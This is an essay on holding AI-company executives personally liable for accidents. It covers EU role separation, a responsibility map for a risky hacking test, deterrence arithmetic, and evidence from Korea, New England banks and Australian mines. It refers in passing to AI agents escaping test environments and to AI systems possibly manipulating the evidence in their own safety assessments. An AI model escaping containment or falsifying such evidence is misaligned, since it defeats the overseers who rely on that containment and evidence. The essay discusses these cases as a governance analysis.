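When an automated system fails, the person closest to it may take the blame, while the technology and the company behind it mostly avoid it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink", for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system she didn't build and may not understand.

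In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and decided not to charge Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But other people had decided how the car would brake and that a single person would monitor it.

A head of safety at an AI developer could end up in the same position without operating any of the systems herself. Suppose a law names her as the responsible person, and she advises against a test. The head of research runs it anyway, and AI agents escape. She then faces an investigation, even if she can prove that she objected, while the head of research is only a witness. Some South Korean companies have appointed safety chiefs to protect their chief executives, and an AI developer might like such a law for the same reason.

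A reasonable argument for naming the head of safety is that it might give her power she lacks. If the company can't run a test without her signature, and she could go to prison for signing wrongly, her colleagues will have to listen to her. This works only if her refusal stops the test and the chief executive can't replace her with someone more willing to sign. A law that relied on her signature would therefore need to prevent the company from dismissing her unless the board approved and recorded why.

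Ryan and colleagues argue against leaving a gap in responsibility. Some philosophers think such a gap isn't so bad, and they cite Munch, who notes that it can spare individuals from unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues respond that people face unfair blame anyway when the gap is left open, and that nobody learns from the accident. They propose writing down who does what before anything goes wrong, which can also protect an engineer who did her part properly.

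### How the EU's code divides the work

Thompson proposed giving some bodies the job of oversight and assigning conflicting responsibilities to different people. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) takes much the same approach to "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. METR's template for companies following the Code (2025) has headings under risk responsibility for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

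The Code separates four jobs. Someone owns the risk, which means managing it from day to day. Someone else supports and monitors that work. A supervisory body oversees the whole process, and internal or external auditors check whether it is adequate. The Code also describes an arrangement that will normally count as compliance:

- **Ownership** goes to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, and through them to managers of particular projects.
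- **Monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the supervisory body.

The Code makes the person who creates a risk responsible for it. The head of safety has her own duties, but she can't become the owner of a test that the research department wanted. This separation also deals with the head of research's conflict of interest, because the head of safety, who has no stake in the model's success, monitors the head of research.

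In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) still describes him as chief science officer, with duties in technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction. If he is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, he is a good fit for the Code's ownership role because he has real power over the work. He would be a poor fit for monitoring, so Anthropic would need another executive for that.

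OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law, and OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Neither the Code nor the EU AI Act punishes the people who hold these jobs, but once a company has written down how it divides responsibility, a prosecutor using another law could use that record much as British regulators used TSB's records against Abarca.

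### Founders, parent companies and trustees

An organisation chart can be misleading if one person controls the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and controls most of its votes, so its board can't realistically dismiss him. A board committee that oversees such a founder can ask questions and publish its concerns, but it can do little more if he ignores them. The same would be true if he gave up his title and kept his shares. The Korean test of who has the final say works better in such cases than a law that names "the chief executive".

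Control of Anthropic is divided between its co-founders and the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Trust's members include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

Anthropic's trustees are part-time outsiders who rely on staff briefings. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for a test they had never heard of, but fair to ask what they had read before they approved a Risk Report that needed their consent.

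The question also arises with parent companies. Google DeepMind has its own management, but Google and Alphabet decide how much computing power it gets and when its models go into Google's products. A rule for AI developers could avoid an acquittal like that of Sampyo's chairman by covering any executive in the corporate group who makes the decision at issue or sets a deadline that leads to it.

The White House Accord shows that who signs for a company can depend only loosely on who has real control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google's signatory was Sundar Pichai, who runs the company, rather than the head of Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI's was its president, Greg Brockman. Either may have been a reasonable choice for a voluntary pledge, but a law with penalties shouldn't let the company choose who carries the responsibility.

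### When agents do the work

A company can't name an AI agent as the responsible person, and it may be unclear which human should answer for one. For example, an engineer might start an agent that creates twenty others, which divide up the work without asking her. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or company, with its legal limits attached to it and checked as it acts.

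They are promoting their own system, but the basic idea of a register doesn't depend on it. The difficulty is deciding whom to name. If the register names the engineer who launched the agents, she takes the blame for a thousand agents she could never have watched. It would be fairer to name whoever set the agents' permissions and whoever approved the number running at once. If an agent creates another, the same people should also answer for the new one.

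Blycha and colleagues argue that executives can no longer treat harm from AI agents exceeding their instructions as unforeseeable, because so many companies have published such incidents. They think many directors don't know that staff are using agents without approval, but that the law would still expect directors to find out. The legal authorities they cite concern directors' duties and negligence in general, so a court might not go as far in a criminal case.

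Agents also affect what an executive can know. In its February policy, Anthropic warned that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and could then manipulate the evidence. An executive who reads a safety report written largely by the model it describes is in a similar position to Anna when she read the plant manager's false valve results, except that nobody can prosecute the model. The executive would need some evidence that the model couldn't have altered, such as logs stored on a separate system.

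### A map for one risky test

Suppose Dana, the chief technology officer from the earlier examples, wants to test how well her company's new model can hack. The model normally runs with filters that block dangerous actions, and the test requires switching them off. A responsibility map for this decision might look like this.

| Person | What she answers for | Evidence she must see first | If she isn't satisfied |
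|---|---|---|---|
| Test leader | The design of the test, and running only the approved version | A reason for switching off each filter, and results from a weaker model | She doesn't submit the test |
| Security chief | Keeping the agents inside, and watching all outgoing traffic | A recent escape attempt by people who didn't build the environment, and a list of unrepaired faults | She keeps the network closed |
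| Head of safety | Monitoring the agents' behaviour, and an independent opinion on the risk | Proof that the monitor catches known bad behaviour, and every alert from similar tests | She objects in writing, which blocks the test unless the chief executive overrules her |
| Duty manager | Stopping the test if a listed warning sign appears | The list of signs, and a successful rehearsal of the shutdown | She stops the test without asking anyone |
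| Dana | The decision to run the test | The others' findings in full, including disagreements | She refuses or changes the test |
| Chief executive | Whether this system exists, has enough money and is followed | A regular list of tests approved, stopped and overruled, and the written objection in any disputed case | She halts all such tests |
| Board safety committee | Whether the chief executive is doing her part | An outside audit, and a private meeting with the head of safety | It orders changes or replaces her |

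Ryan and colleagues suggest checking such a map for responsibilities that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. OpenAI's account of last summer may include an example, because the warning signs seen in May had not reached the leaders of the July response when the hacking tests restarted. Dana's map would help only if a restart counted as a new decision, which would require the head of safety to collect the earlier alerts and Dana to read them.

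Even a careful plan risks giving two people the same duty. Outgoing traffic from the test concerns both the security chief and the head of safety, but if both must monitor it, each may assume the other is doing so. The map assigns that duty to the security chief alone.

The evidence column makes the map fair to the people on it. If the security chief reported a serious fault and Dana ran the test anyway, Dana should answer for the escape. If the security chief knew of the fault and left it off the list, she should carry most of the responsibility, provided Dana had no other reason to suspect a problem. The duty manager would be easy to blame because she was the last person who could have stopped the escape, so an investigator should first ask whether anyone had shown her the list of signs and whether the shutdown worked when she tried it.

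### One accountable person or several?

The strongest reason to name one person is that people who share a responsibility can each assume someone else has checked. A single name also saves the regulator a lot of money, because it doesn't need a seven-week trial to find out who was in charge. Most of the value of the British finance regime comes from naming one person for each responsibility, although it let Abarca share one with a colleague.

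But nobody can know everything in the map. If only the chief executive is named, she will depend on summaries written by people who have less reason to be candid because they won't suffer for mistakes. If only the head of research is named, the company loses a second person who can say no. Anthropic has two people decide jointly, but this provides that check only if a disagreement between them stops the work. Its rules on Risk Reports don't cover disagreements, and the chief executive would probably win one.

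It is better to make one person responsible for each decision and other people responsible for the facts behind it. Dana alone would answer for running the test. The security chief and the head of safety would answer for the accuracy and care of what they told her, but not for her choice. The chief executive would answer for the system, and for any decision in which she overruled an objection. Several people would then have personal duties, but no two would share the same one.

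Some of this would be excessive for a developer with thirty employees, where Dana might do three of these jobs herself. Monitoring is the one job she shouldn't combine with the others, even if the company has to hire a part-time outsider to do it.

The map can also show that nobody deserves punishment. The agents might get out through a flaw that no one knew about, even though the escape test was sound, the monitor worked and the duty manager reacted at once. The company might then have to pay for the damage, but a prosecutor would have no basis for charging Dana other than her job title.

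## Does personal exposure make companies safer?

With a responsibility map like Dana's, a prosecutor would know whom to charge after an accident. That makes companies safer only if the threat of a charge changes what people do beforehand. The best evidence that personal liability can change behavior comes from bankers in nineteenth-century New England, who risked their own households' money. The evidence on modern safety laws is much weaker. A South Korean law threatens chief executives with long prison terms, but the most careful study of its early effects found no significant fall in deaths.

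### A launch bonus against a small chance of prison

The economic argument for these laws assumes that executives weigh the expected penalty when deciding whether to cut corners on safety. An executive's expected loss depends on how likely a penalty is, how severe it is, and how much of the company's own loss she bears personally.

Suppose Dana will get a $2 million bonus if her company releases its new model on time. A proper containment test would take another month. Skipping it would raise the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the company $1 billion, and Dana, who owns 0.5% of the shares, would lose $5 million of that. Prosecutors would convict her after one in ten such accidents. Suppose also that she would pay $50 million to avoid prison.

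Her expected loss from skipping the test is:

1% × (10% × $50 million + 0.5% × $1 billion) = 1% × ($5 million + $5 million) = $100,000

The bonus is worth twenty times as much, so a purely selfish Dana skips the test. Her choice costs the company $10 million on average, so the company would do better to wait unless a month's delay costs more.

Longer prison sentences barely help. If Dana dreaded prison twice as much, her expected loss would rise to $150,000. Even if every accident led to her conviction, her expected loss would be only $550,000, because an accident is so unlikely.

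A law can avoid this problem by punishing the skipped test itself. Suppose inspectors discover one skipped test in five, and the penalty is a ban from senior posts that Dana would pay $15 million to avoid. Her expected loss is $3 million, so she runs the test. She fears the ban much less than prison, but it deters her more because inspectors don't have to wait for an accident. The Australian officer's duty works this way on paper, since an officer can breach it even if nobody gets hurt.

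Real executives don't make this calculation. Some fear prison far more than the odds justify, so the threat works better on them than the calculation suggests. Others are sure that their own product is safe and put the chance of an accident near zero, so a harsher sentence adds very little to the punishment they expect.

The example also assumes that workers will do what Dana decides. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, analysed the Korean law with game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to each other's choices. They showed that making executives more responsible does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the analysis has to include how much control executives have over their workers. At Tony Gibson's port, for example, the night shift broke a rule about keeping clear of the crane.

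### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

To test whether liability changes behaviour, a researcher needs to compare similar people who stand to lose different amounts. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) makes this comparison among the men who ran New England's banks between 1867 and 1880.

Traditionally, much of a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it if he failed to pay his debts. New marital property laws protected the wife's wealth, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same state and year could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on whether they had married before or after the law changed.

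The banks whose managers had married later, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital. They made more risky and fraudulent loans and were slower to admit their losses. When the Long Depression began in 1873, they lost more capital and more deposits.

This study can establish causation, or come close to it, because a banker's wedding date has little to do with how he would otherwise run a bank. The obvious weakness is that men who married later were probably younger, and younger men may take more risks. But the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which youth alone would not explain.

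The researchers also tested whether liability made bankers too timid to lend for useful but risky projects. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Koudijs and colleagues describe checking which of about 1,000 firms in the 1870 census of manufacturers had adopted steam power, which needed a large investment up front. Firms in counties with more banking capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the bank presidents had married before or after the law.

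In Dana's calculation, these bankers' exposure corresponds to the 0.5% shareholding, not the prison sentence. A banker with more of his household's wealth exposed lost more when the bank failed, and no prosecutor had to prove neglect. The study is therefore good evidence for making managers share in their company's losses, but only indirect evidence for the threat of prison. Bad loans also tend to fail within a few years, while the banker is still there to bear the losses.

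### Korea's deaths before and after the Act

South Korea offers a more direct test of criminal penalties, because the Serious Accidents Punishment Act covered larger workplaces from January 2022 and most smaller ones only two years later. Park, Woo and Lee, writing in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, used national statistics for 2017 to 2023 to compare changes in injury, disease and death rates between enterprises that the Act covered and those it did not yet cover. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally. If death rates had fallen by 5% at the covered enterprises and 3% at the others, the estimated effect of the Act would be the extra two points.

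The researchers found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths nationwide, meaning any difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Disease rates did fall significantly in construction, but this is only weak evidence for the Act, because many occupational diseases take years to develop and researchers who test several outcomes will sometimes find one that changed by chance.

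This design can show causation if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the Act, which is doubtful because large and small firms differ in many ways. Small-firm owners also knew that the Act would apply to them in 2024, and any who prepared early would have made its measured effect smaller.

A bigger limitation is that the study covers two years in which the authorities hardly used the Act. According to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026), the number of people indicted rose from 12 in 2022 to 185 in 2025, and the number sentenced from 28 in 2023 to 100 in 2025. Executives in 2022 could not have known how slowly prosecutors would move, so the threat may still have worried them. But the finding is weak evidence of what a well-enforced law would do.

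The raw totals cannot show whether the Act reduced deaths, though people on both sides quote them. Deaths that the labour ministry investigated fell from 644 in 2022 to 605 in 2025. They dropped by 7.1% in 2023, and according to Kim (2024), some analysts credited the Act while the government declined to. They rose by 16 in 2025, according to Financial News' *Deaths from occupational accidents rose by 16 to 605 last year* (2026).

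Korean workplaces had been getting safer long before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that fatal accidents among insured workers fell from 1,476 in 2000 to 828 in 2021, an average fall of nearly 3% a year, while the number of insured workers doubled. The ministry's total, which counts fewer cases, fell by about 2% a year from 2022 to 2025. These figures don't show that the Act sped up the improvement.

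### The sharp fall in 2026

Deaths then dropped steeply. The table gives the ministry's totals for the first nine months of each year, from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) and Segye Ilbo's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나*. Larger workplaces are those the Act covered from the start.

| January to September | Deaths at larger workplaces | Deaths at smaller workplaces | Total |
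|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 194 | 249 | 443 |
| 2025 | 182 | 275 | 457 |
| 2026 | 143 | 223 | 366 |

Deaths at larger workplaces in Korea fell by a quarter over two years, while courts were finally sentencing a fair number of executives. Park Kwi-cheon, a law professor at Ewha Womans University, had already concluded from the 2025 figures that strong sanctions seemed to have reduced deaths at large companies, but that penalties alone could not do so at small ones.

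The construction slump is a serious rival explanation. The number of insured construction workers had fallen for 38 months in a row by September 2026, and falls should decrease when fewer people work on scaffolding. BizHankook reports that construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024. The labour ministry disputes this explanation for 2026 because the number of building sites rose even as the number of workers fell, which would fit a shift to more but smaller sites.

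Deaths rose in manufacturing, which is less affected by the building trade. 이 (2026), in *산재 사망 역대 최저인데…화재·폭발 사망은 46% 늘었다*, reports an increase from 55 to 72 at manufacturers with 50 or more employees. A factory fire in Daejeon killed 14 people in March, and an explosion at a Hanwha Aerospace plant in the same city killed five in June. Both came within a year of the 15-year sentence that the trial court gave Aricell's chief executive over a similar disaster. Across all industries, fatal fires and explosions fell from 21 to 17, but the deaths they caused rose from 26 to 38. One or two large accidents can dominate a year's figures, so annual totals are a poor way to judge whether a law prevents disasters.

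A single good year can be misleading. BizHankook counts 27 deaths at the country's ten largest builders in 2022 and 10 in 2023. The drop looked like a success for the Act, but deaths more than doubled in 2024.

### Small firms, slow cases and what employers report

The Act may have worked better at small firms, contrary to Park Kwi-cheon's reading. In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, judged that the Act had not yet met its goals. Its director said that deaths had fallen significantly only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*.

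The National Assembly Library's figures are similar. At workplaces of that size and on smaller construction projects, fatal accidents averaged 371 a year in the two years before the Act covered them and 345 in the two years after. Workplaces with fewer than five employees are exempt, and deaths there rose between 2024 and 2025, from 49 to 70 in construction and from 39 to 46 in other industries.

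An effect at small firms would make sense because the owner of a firm with twenty workers can personally tell someone to put on a harness. Park and Hahn's analysis depends on that kind of control. But the Library compared the two groups over different years, and a family business with three workers is a poor comparison for a factory with forty. The results therefore suggest, but don't prove, that the Act worked.

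NARS attributes the disappointing results partly to slow investigations, which keep the chance of punishment low in Dana's calculation. The director's remedy was faster investigations, sentencing guidelines and fines linked to sales.

President Lee Jae-myung told his cabinet in October 2026 that punishing people after an accident has little effect, and that the state should instead penalise companies heavily for failing to take precautions. He would rather make the company that profits from the failure bear the cost than criminally punish working-level staff. The new law promulgated that day only partly follows this reasoning, because it allows fines of up to 5% of operating profit but only for a company where accidents have killed at least three workers in a year.

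Surveys of how companies responded show mixed results. In *70% of Budgets Increased for Serious Accident Prevention Law*, Choi reports an employers' federation survey of 367 firms with at least 50 employees. About 70% had raised their safety budgets, and 69% said their management had become significantly more interested in safety. In another industry group's survey of 295 firms, reported by 아시아경제, 49.2% said their safety activities had not changed and 8.5% said they had decreased. Neither survey can show that the Act prevented an accident. The finding that it made managers pay attention is more believable because employers' groups mostly dislike the Act.

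The Act may also have drawbacks that don't appear in accident statistics. A team led by Kyunghyun Kim of Keimyung University linked it to lower spending on environmental, social and other long-term projects, according to Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Restricts Corporate ESG Investment*. The New England study found no such effect, but it covered only steam engines.

### Laws that are hard to test

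Researchers in Britain have studied directors by asking them questions. In 2005 the government asked the safety authorities to evaluate the existing measures on directors' responsibility, including voluntary ones, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists the research that followed. Greenstreet Berman, a consultancy, had already reviewed what makes companies comply, and the authorities based their preferred mix of inspection, advice and enforcement on that review, according to Brightmine's *Pick 'n' mix*. Two professors then reviewed the work on directors by Greenstreet Berman and others (James and Wright, in *Directors' responsibilities for health and safety*).

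For HSE's *Director leadership behaviour research*, interviewers spoke to directors, safety managers and shop-floor workers in 30 organisations to find out what directors meant when they claimed to have acted on safety, and whether any of it had reached the shop floor. This is a good way to catch directors who exaggerate, but it cannot show whether a legal duty would have prevented accidents, because British directors had no such duty.

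Personnel Today's *Adopting statutory health and safety duties for directors would save lives* reported a claimed 25% reduction in accidents where the law gives directors safety duties. The claim came from a report by the Centre for Corporate Accountability, a campaign group, which the construction union Ucatt commissioned. The figure deserves little weight without a comparison with similar companies whose directors had no such duties over the same years.

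Australian states adopted officers' duties at different times, and Victoria never has, so the country should be an ideal place to study them. But studies that use these differences to isolate the effect on deaths are hard to find, and the small number of deaths is an obstacle. A state with a quarter of Australia's 180 deaths at work in 2025 would have about 45 a year, and chance alone would commonly move that figure by six or seven in either direction. If a new law prevented 10% of those deaths, four or five a year, the effect could take a decade to notice.

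The effects of the finance rules are hard to isolate. British banks all came under the senior managers regime on the same day in 2016, leaving no similar banks outside it for comparison. The 2013 Act that created the regime also made large banks separate their ordinary banking from their riskier business. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced certification for every listed company at about the same time as a new regulator for auditors and new rules on internal controls. If banks became more cautious or accounts more reliable, certification or named responsibility may have contributed, but simply comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects from those of the other changes.

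### Who ends up paying

The threat is weaker still if someone else pays the fine. Suppose a court fines Dana $1 million and her company reimburses her. The shareholders have then paid the fine, and Dana has lost only her reputation.

Delaware, where OpenAI's main company is registered, lets a company repay an officer's legal costs, settlements and even fines if the officer acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. An executive convicted because of their position, as John Park was, might well qualify, but one who knowingly broke the law would not. The company can also buy insurance for its officers. British law, by contrast, does not let a company indemnify its directors against criminal fines.

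The Australian bans on insuring against industrial manslaughter fines generally still let people insure their legal costs, which seems right, since a seven-week trial could ruin an innocent person. One argument against the bans is that an insurer that expects to pay for a company's mistakes has a reason to inspect it and to charge careless firms more. That helps only if the insurer can recognize a careless firm, and few insurers can yet judge an AI developer's test environment.

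Companies can also pay executives more to take on legal risk, but this does little to weaken the deterrent. If an executive's salary goes up by $200,000 a year because of the risk, she still loses just as much when a court convicts her, so she has the same reason to run a safety test.

The best argument for including prison and bans from office in these laws is that executives can't insure against them and nobody can fully compensate executives for them. That argument depends on courts using these penalties, and Korean judges have suspended most sentences. In Britain, a trade union and the Centre for Corporate Accountability found that no director convicted of a safety offence between April 2002 and March 2004 went to prison or was banned from running a company, according to Personnel Today's *Directors not called to account for health and safety breaches*. Convictions of leaders of large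 companies are very rare everywhere, so the chief executive of a big firm could reasonably see prison as a risk only for people who run small businesses.

### The case for deterring AI executives

The economist Dean Baker argues directly for personal exposure in an opinion piece for Common Dreams. He thinks the people who run AI companies know that their products are dangerous and continue because it makes them rich. He wants the companies to be fully liable for any harm, and executives to know that they "may face criminal liability". Baker would welcome sensible regulation but doubts that the current US administration could provide it, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits.

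He also answers the objection that the accident is too unlikely for the threat of punishment to deter anyone. He sets aside human extinction and imagines an AI system that breaks into a city's traffic controls, falsifies the results of a drug trial, or wrecks a bank's records. Each is improbable, but there may be millions of such possibilities, so one of them will probably happen fairly soon. If he is right, the 1% in Dana's calculation is too low, and the threat of punishment is a stronger deterrent.

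Baker compares careless AI developers to drunk drivers. The comparison is useful, though it supports a rather different law from the one he mainly describes, because police can stop a drunk driver before he hits anyone and measure his breath alcohol against a fixed limit. Baker would apply the same standard to companies that test models "without appropriate safeguards", but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent limit.

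Senator Hawley made a more modest prediction at the Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that if AI companies knew they would be liable for what their agents did, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train them, according to MeriTalk. He was talking about companies, not their leaders. He is probably right that liability would make companies somewhat more careful, but they already face lawsuits and investigations, so it is unclear how much a new law would add.

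Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm caused by AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Developers of more limited or controllable systems would get safe harbours, or legal protection from this liability. In Dana's sum, strict liability raises the chance that someone pays after an accident. The sum doesn't include the effect of safe harbours, which would let a developer avoid the risk altogether by building a different product. If this kind of liability reached executives personally, they would have a reason to prefer the safer product even when the riskier one promised a larger bonus. Strict liability that carried prison sentences, though, would face the objections that American judges raised in *DeCoster*.

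### Rich founders, vast harms and a race

Deterrence is weakest for the people at the very top. Suppose a founder owns 5% of an AI company worth $500 billion, and releasing a model before a rival would raise the company's value by a tenth, earning her $2.5 billion. If the other odds are the same as Dana's, her chance of prison is one in a thousand. For that alone to deter her, she would have to value her freedom at $2.5 trillion. Even if an accident wiped out the whole company, her expected loss would be 1% of her $25 billion stake, or $250 million, a tenth of what she stands to gain.

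This founder already stands to lose far more than any court would fine her. If she still takes the risk, she must think that an accident is very unlikely or that winning matters enormously, and a fine would change neither belief.

Harm on a vast scale makes this worse. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, its owners lose no more money if the disaster is ten times larger. Prison terms are also limited, to a lifetime. The heads of three leading developers have acknowledged the risk of human extinction, and if that risk doesn't slow them down, the threat of prison seems unlikely to.

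Aguirre describes a race in which each company or country believes it would be the best steward of the technology. Some AI executives may sincerely believe this. Those who do would have a reason to run legal risks that a merely greedy executive would avoid, because they think the world is safer if they win. The Law Commission's worry about deterring people from becoming directors also applies here. If the threat of prison drives cautious people out of these jobs, those who remain may be the ones who think nothing can go wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the opposite could happen if the threat gave cautious executives a good excuse to say no to their colleagues.

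The race is also a reason to have a law, though. A developer that delays a release on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the same rule binds every American developer, none of them loses customers to another by obeying it. The rule would not bind a company in China that never sells in the United States. At Hawley's hearing, the Republican senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott both stressed competition with China.

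Personal exposure is more likely to prevent common failures than a single catastrophe. Judging by California's complaint against OpenAI, agents already get out of their test environments fairly often. A law could require a named executive to read the alerts from the last test before approving the next one, and inspectors could check the records every few months. Dana would then face roughly the one-in-five chance of discovery that made her run the containment test. The founder has much more to gain, so the rule would influence her less, but she can't restart the test until someone in Dana's job is willing to sign for it.

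## Does personal exposure produce paperwork instead of safety?

If inspectors judge an executive by her records, she has a reason to improve the records whether or not she improves the safety tests. This can lead to defensive paperwork, which people produce mainly to protect themselves from blame. Interviews in Australian coal mines suggest that prosecuting individuals made managers more guarded and led companies to call in lawyers sooner. Nobody seems to have measured whether these reactions reduced safety more than the prosecutions improved it.

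### Why a frightened executive might buy the report

Suppose Dana has the budget to repair the test network or to hire a consultant to write that her precautions are reasonable, but not both. The repair would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The consultant's report would leave that chance unchanged but cut her chance of being convicted after an accident from 10% to 2%.

As before, she would pay $50 million to avoid prison. If she owns no shares, the repair reduces her expected loss by $25,000 and the consultant's report reduces it by $40,000, so she buys the report. The repair would have saved her company $5 million on average.

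If she owns 0.5% of the company, she also loses money when it does, so the repair becomes worth $50,000 to her and she chooses it. But if she dreaded prison twice as much, the repair would be worth $75,000 and the report $80,000, and she would choose the consultant's report again. A harsher sentence raises the value of anything that helps avoid conviction, including things that prevent no accidents.

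The example assumes that the consultant would impress a jury. If prosecutors could show that Dana knew the network was faulty and paid for a report instead of fixing it, the report would count against her. So the problem depends heavily on what courts and inspectors accept as proof. Many records are also useful, such as a list of unrepaired faults that the next shift reads before starting a machine.

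### Safety clutter

In 2018 the safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan and their colleagues defined safety clutter as the "accumulation of safety procedures, documents, roles and activities" that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the actual work safer, according to a position paper from the Australian university RMIT. *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about their research, lists three tests for it: whether an activity contributes to safety, how confident people are that it does, and whether they agree. Duplication is the easiest kind to spot, and a company can drop one of two forms that do the same job.

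Safety clutter builds up because adding activities is easier than removing them. None of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, according to *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a news item from the safety software company myosh. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (AIHS, 2026) reports the same pattern in construction firms. After a serious accident, companies imposed blanket requirements on work where the risk did not exist. Firms also kept using their overall injury rate to judge the risk of serious injuries, although the evidence does not support this.

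Personal liability would plausibly increase useless safety paperwork. A manager who abolishes a useless checklist gets little credit for the hours she saves, and if someone is hurt the next month, a prosecutor will ask her why she abolished it. But the research on this clutter does not show that liability causes it. Clients and head offices also demand forms, and companies accumulate them where no executive has ever faced a charge. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without personal liability for their officers.

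South Korea's 2022 Act requires chief executives to set up procedures and check them, which could add paperwork. Cho (2022), who works for a large builder, describes a common complaint that safety managers on construction sites have too many documents to complete to inspect the work. He thinks few of the documents are unnecessary, and notes that they serve as evidence after an accident. He also quotes the head of the state's safety agency, who told labour inspectors not to mistake checking documents for inspecting a site. But his paper is weak evidence about the Act's effects, because he submitted it only five months after the Act took effect and blames the authorities' older habit of demanding more paperwork after each big accident.

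Spending figures are inconclusive too. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions objected that an employers' federation survey on safety budgets gave percentages without amounts. A firm that raised its budget from 1 million won to 1.4 million won, about $950, could report a 40% increase. Big Korean law firms say they are doing more advisory work for companies, but in Asia Business Daily's *Responding to the Serious Accidents Punishment Act* they attribute this to changes in company and trade union law in 2025.

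### What prosecutions did to Australian mines

The most detailed evidence comes from New South Wales. In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. The mine had relied on a government department's inaccurate plans of those workings. Courts found two companies and two mine managers guilty, and fined one manager $42,000.

In the seven years before the accident, 33 people had died in the state's coal mines and the regulator had prosecuted nobody. Afterwards the state created an investigations unit staffed mainly by former police officers, and by August 2008 prosecutors had won 33 cases under a new enforcement policy.

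*Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) describes how this affected relations between mines and inspectors. The study drew on 151 interviews, split about evenly between managers and workers, at 13 mines belonging to three companies. It also covered 12 people at the companies' head offices, ten inspectors and eight union officials.

Managers and inspectors agreed that the flow of information had broken down. Mines that had once handed over documents voluntarily now withheld them for fear that inspectors would use them in a prosecution. One inspector estimated that managers refused to talk without a lawyer present 10 to 20% of the time. Companies brought in their lawyers at the start of an accident investigation, which had been highly unusual before Gretley. One company told a government review in 2005 that the lessons from fatal accidents took more than two years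 to come out because nobody involved would speak while a prosecution was under way.

Inspectors became defensive too. Many stopped giving advice for fear that a company would quote it in court, and they preferred written notices to conversations. Gunningham (2007), in *Prosecution for OHS Offences*, adds that companies put much effort into training their staff not to incriminate themselves. This training did not address physical hazards such as roof falls and flooding.

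Several inspectors also said they often found basic breaches at mines that had recently passed a company audit, and some thought the companies designed the audits to make conditions look better than they were. This is close to paperwork replacing safety, but the study does not show that fear of prosecution caused it, and a head office may want a flattering audit for other reasons.

The Australian coal industry's research programme helped pay for the study, and managers who might be prosecuted have an obvious motive for saying that prosecution does harm. The finding is credible mainly because the inspectors said much the same. The study is weaker evidence of the size of the effect. Managers said fear might discourage people from reporting incidents, but the researchers did not compare the number of reports before and after Gretley. They found no credible statistics on how the mistrust had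 affected safety, and acknowledged that any benefit from prosecutions might take time to appear.

The openness that managers missed had also carried little risk for them, since a manager can safely be candid with an inspector who never acts on what he hears. Gunningham's research in the 1980s found that inspectors at an asbestos mine routinely warned its managers of visits in advance, giving them time to clean up the worst breaches.

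### Who would take the job?

Personal liability may also lead capable people to refuse a post that could bring them a criminal record. The Mine Managers Association of Australia claimed that prosecutions were causing an "exodus" of experienced managers. Head office managers told Gunningham and Sinclair about particular people, including new graduates and experienced staff, who had turned down the posts at mines that carried legal responsibility.

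They gave examples but no totals, and Gunningham mentions that the industry was severely short of labour at the time, so some posts would have stayed empty anyway. The claims also concern mine managers, who had less power and presumably less pay than a chief executive. One told Gunningham that his superior had overruled his objections to the layout of his mine, yet he was "the statutory person who would take the fall", and it is sensible to refuse a job on those terms.

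The head of safety at an AI developer could be in the same position if a law made her answer for tests she couldn't stop. There seems to be no study of whether legal risk has discouraged anyone from taking a senior job at an AI company.

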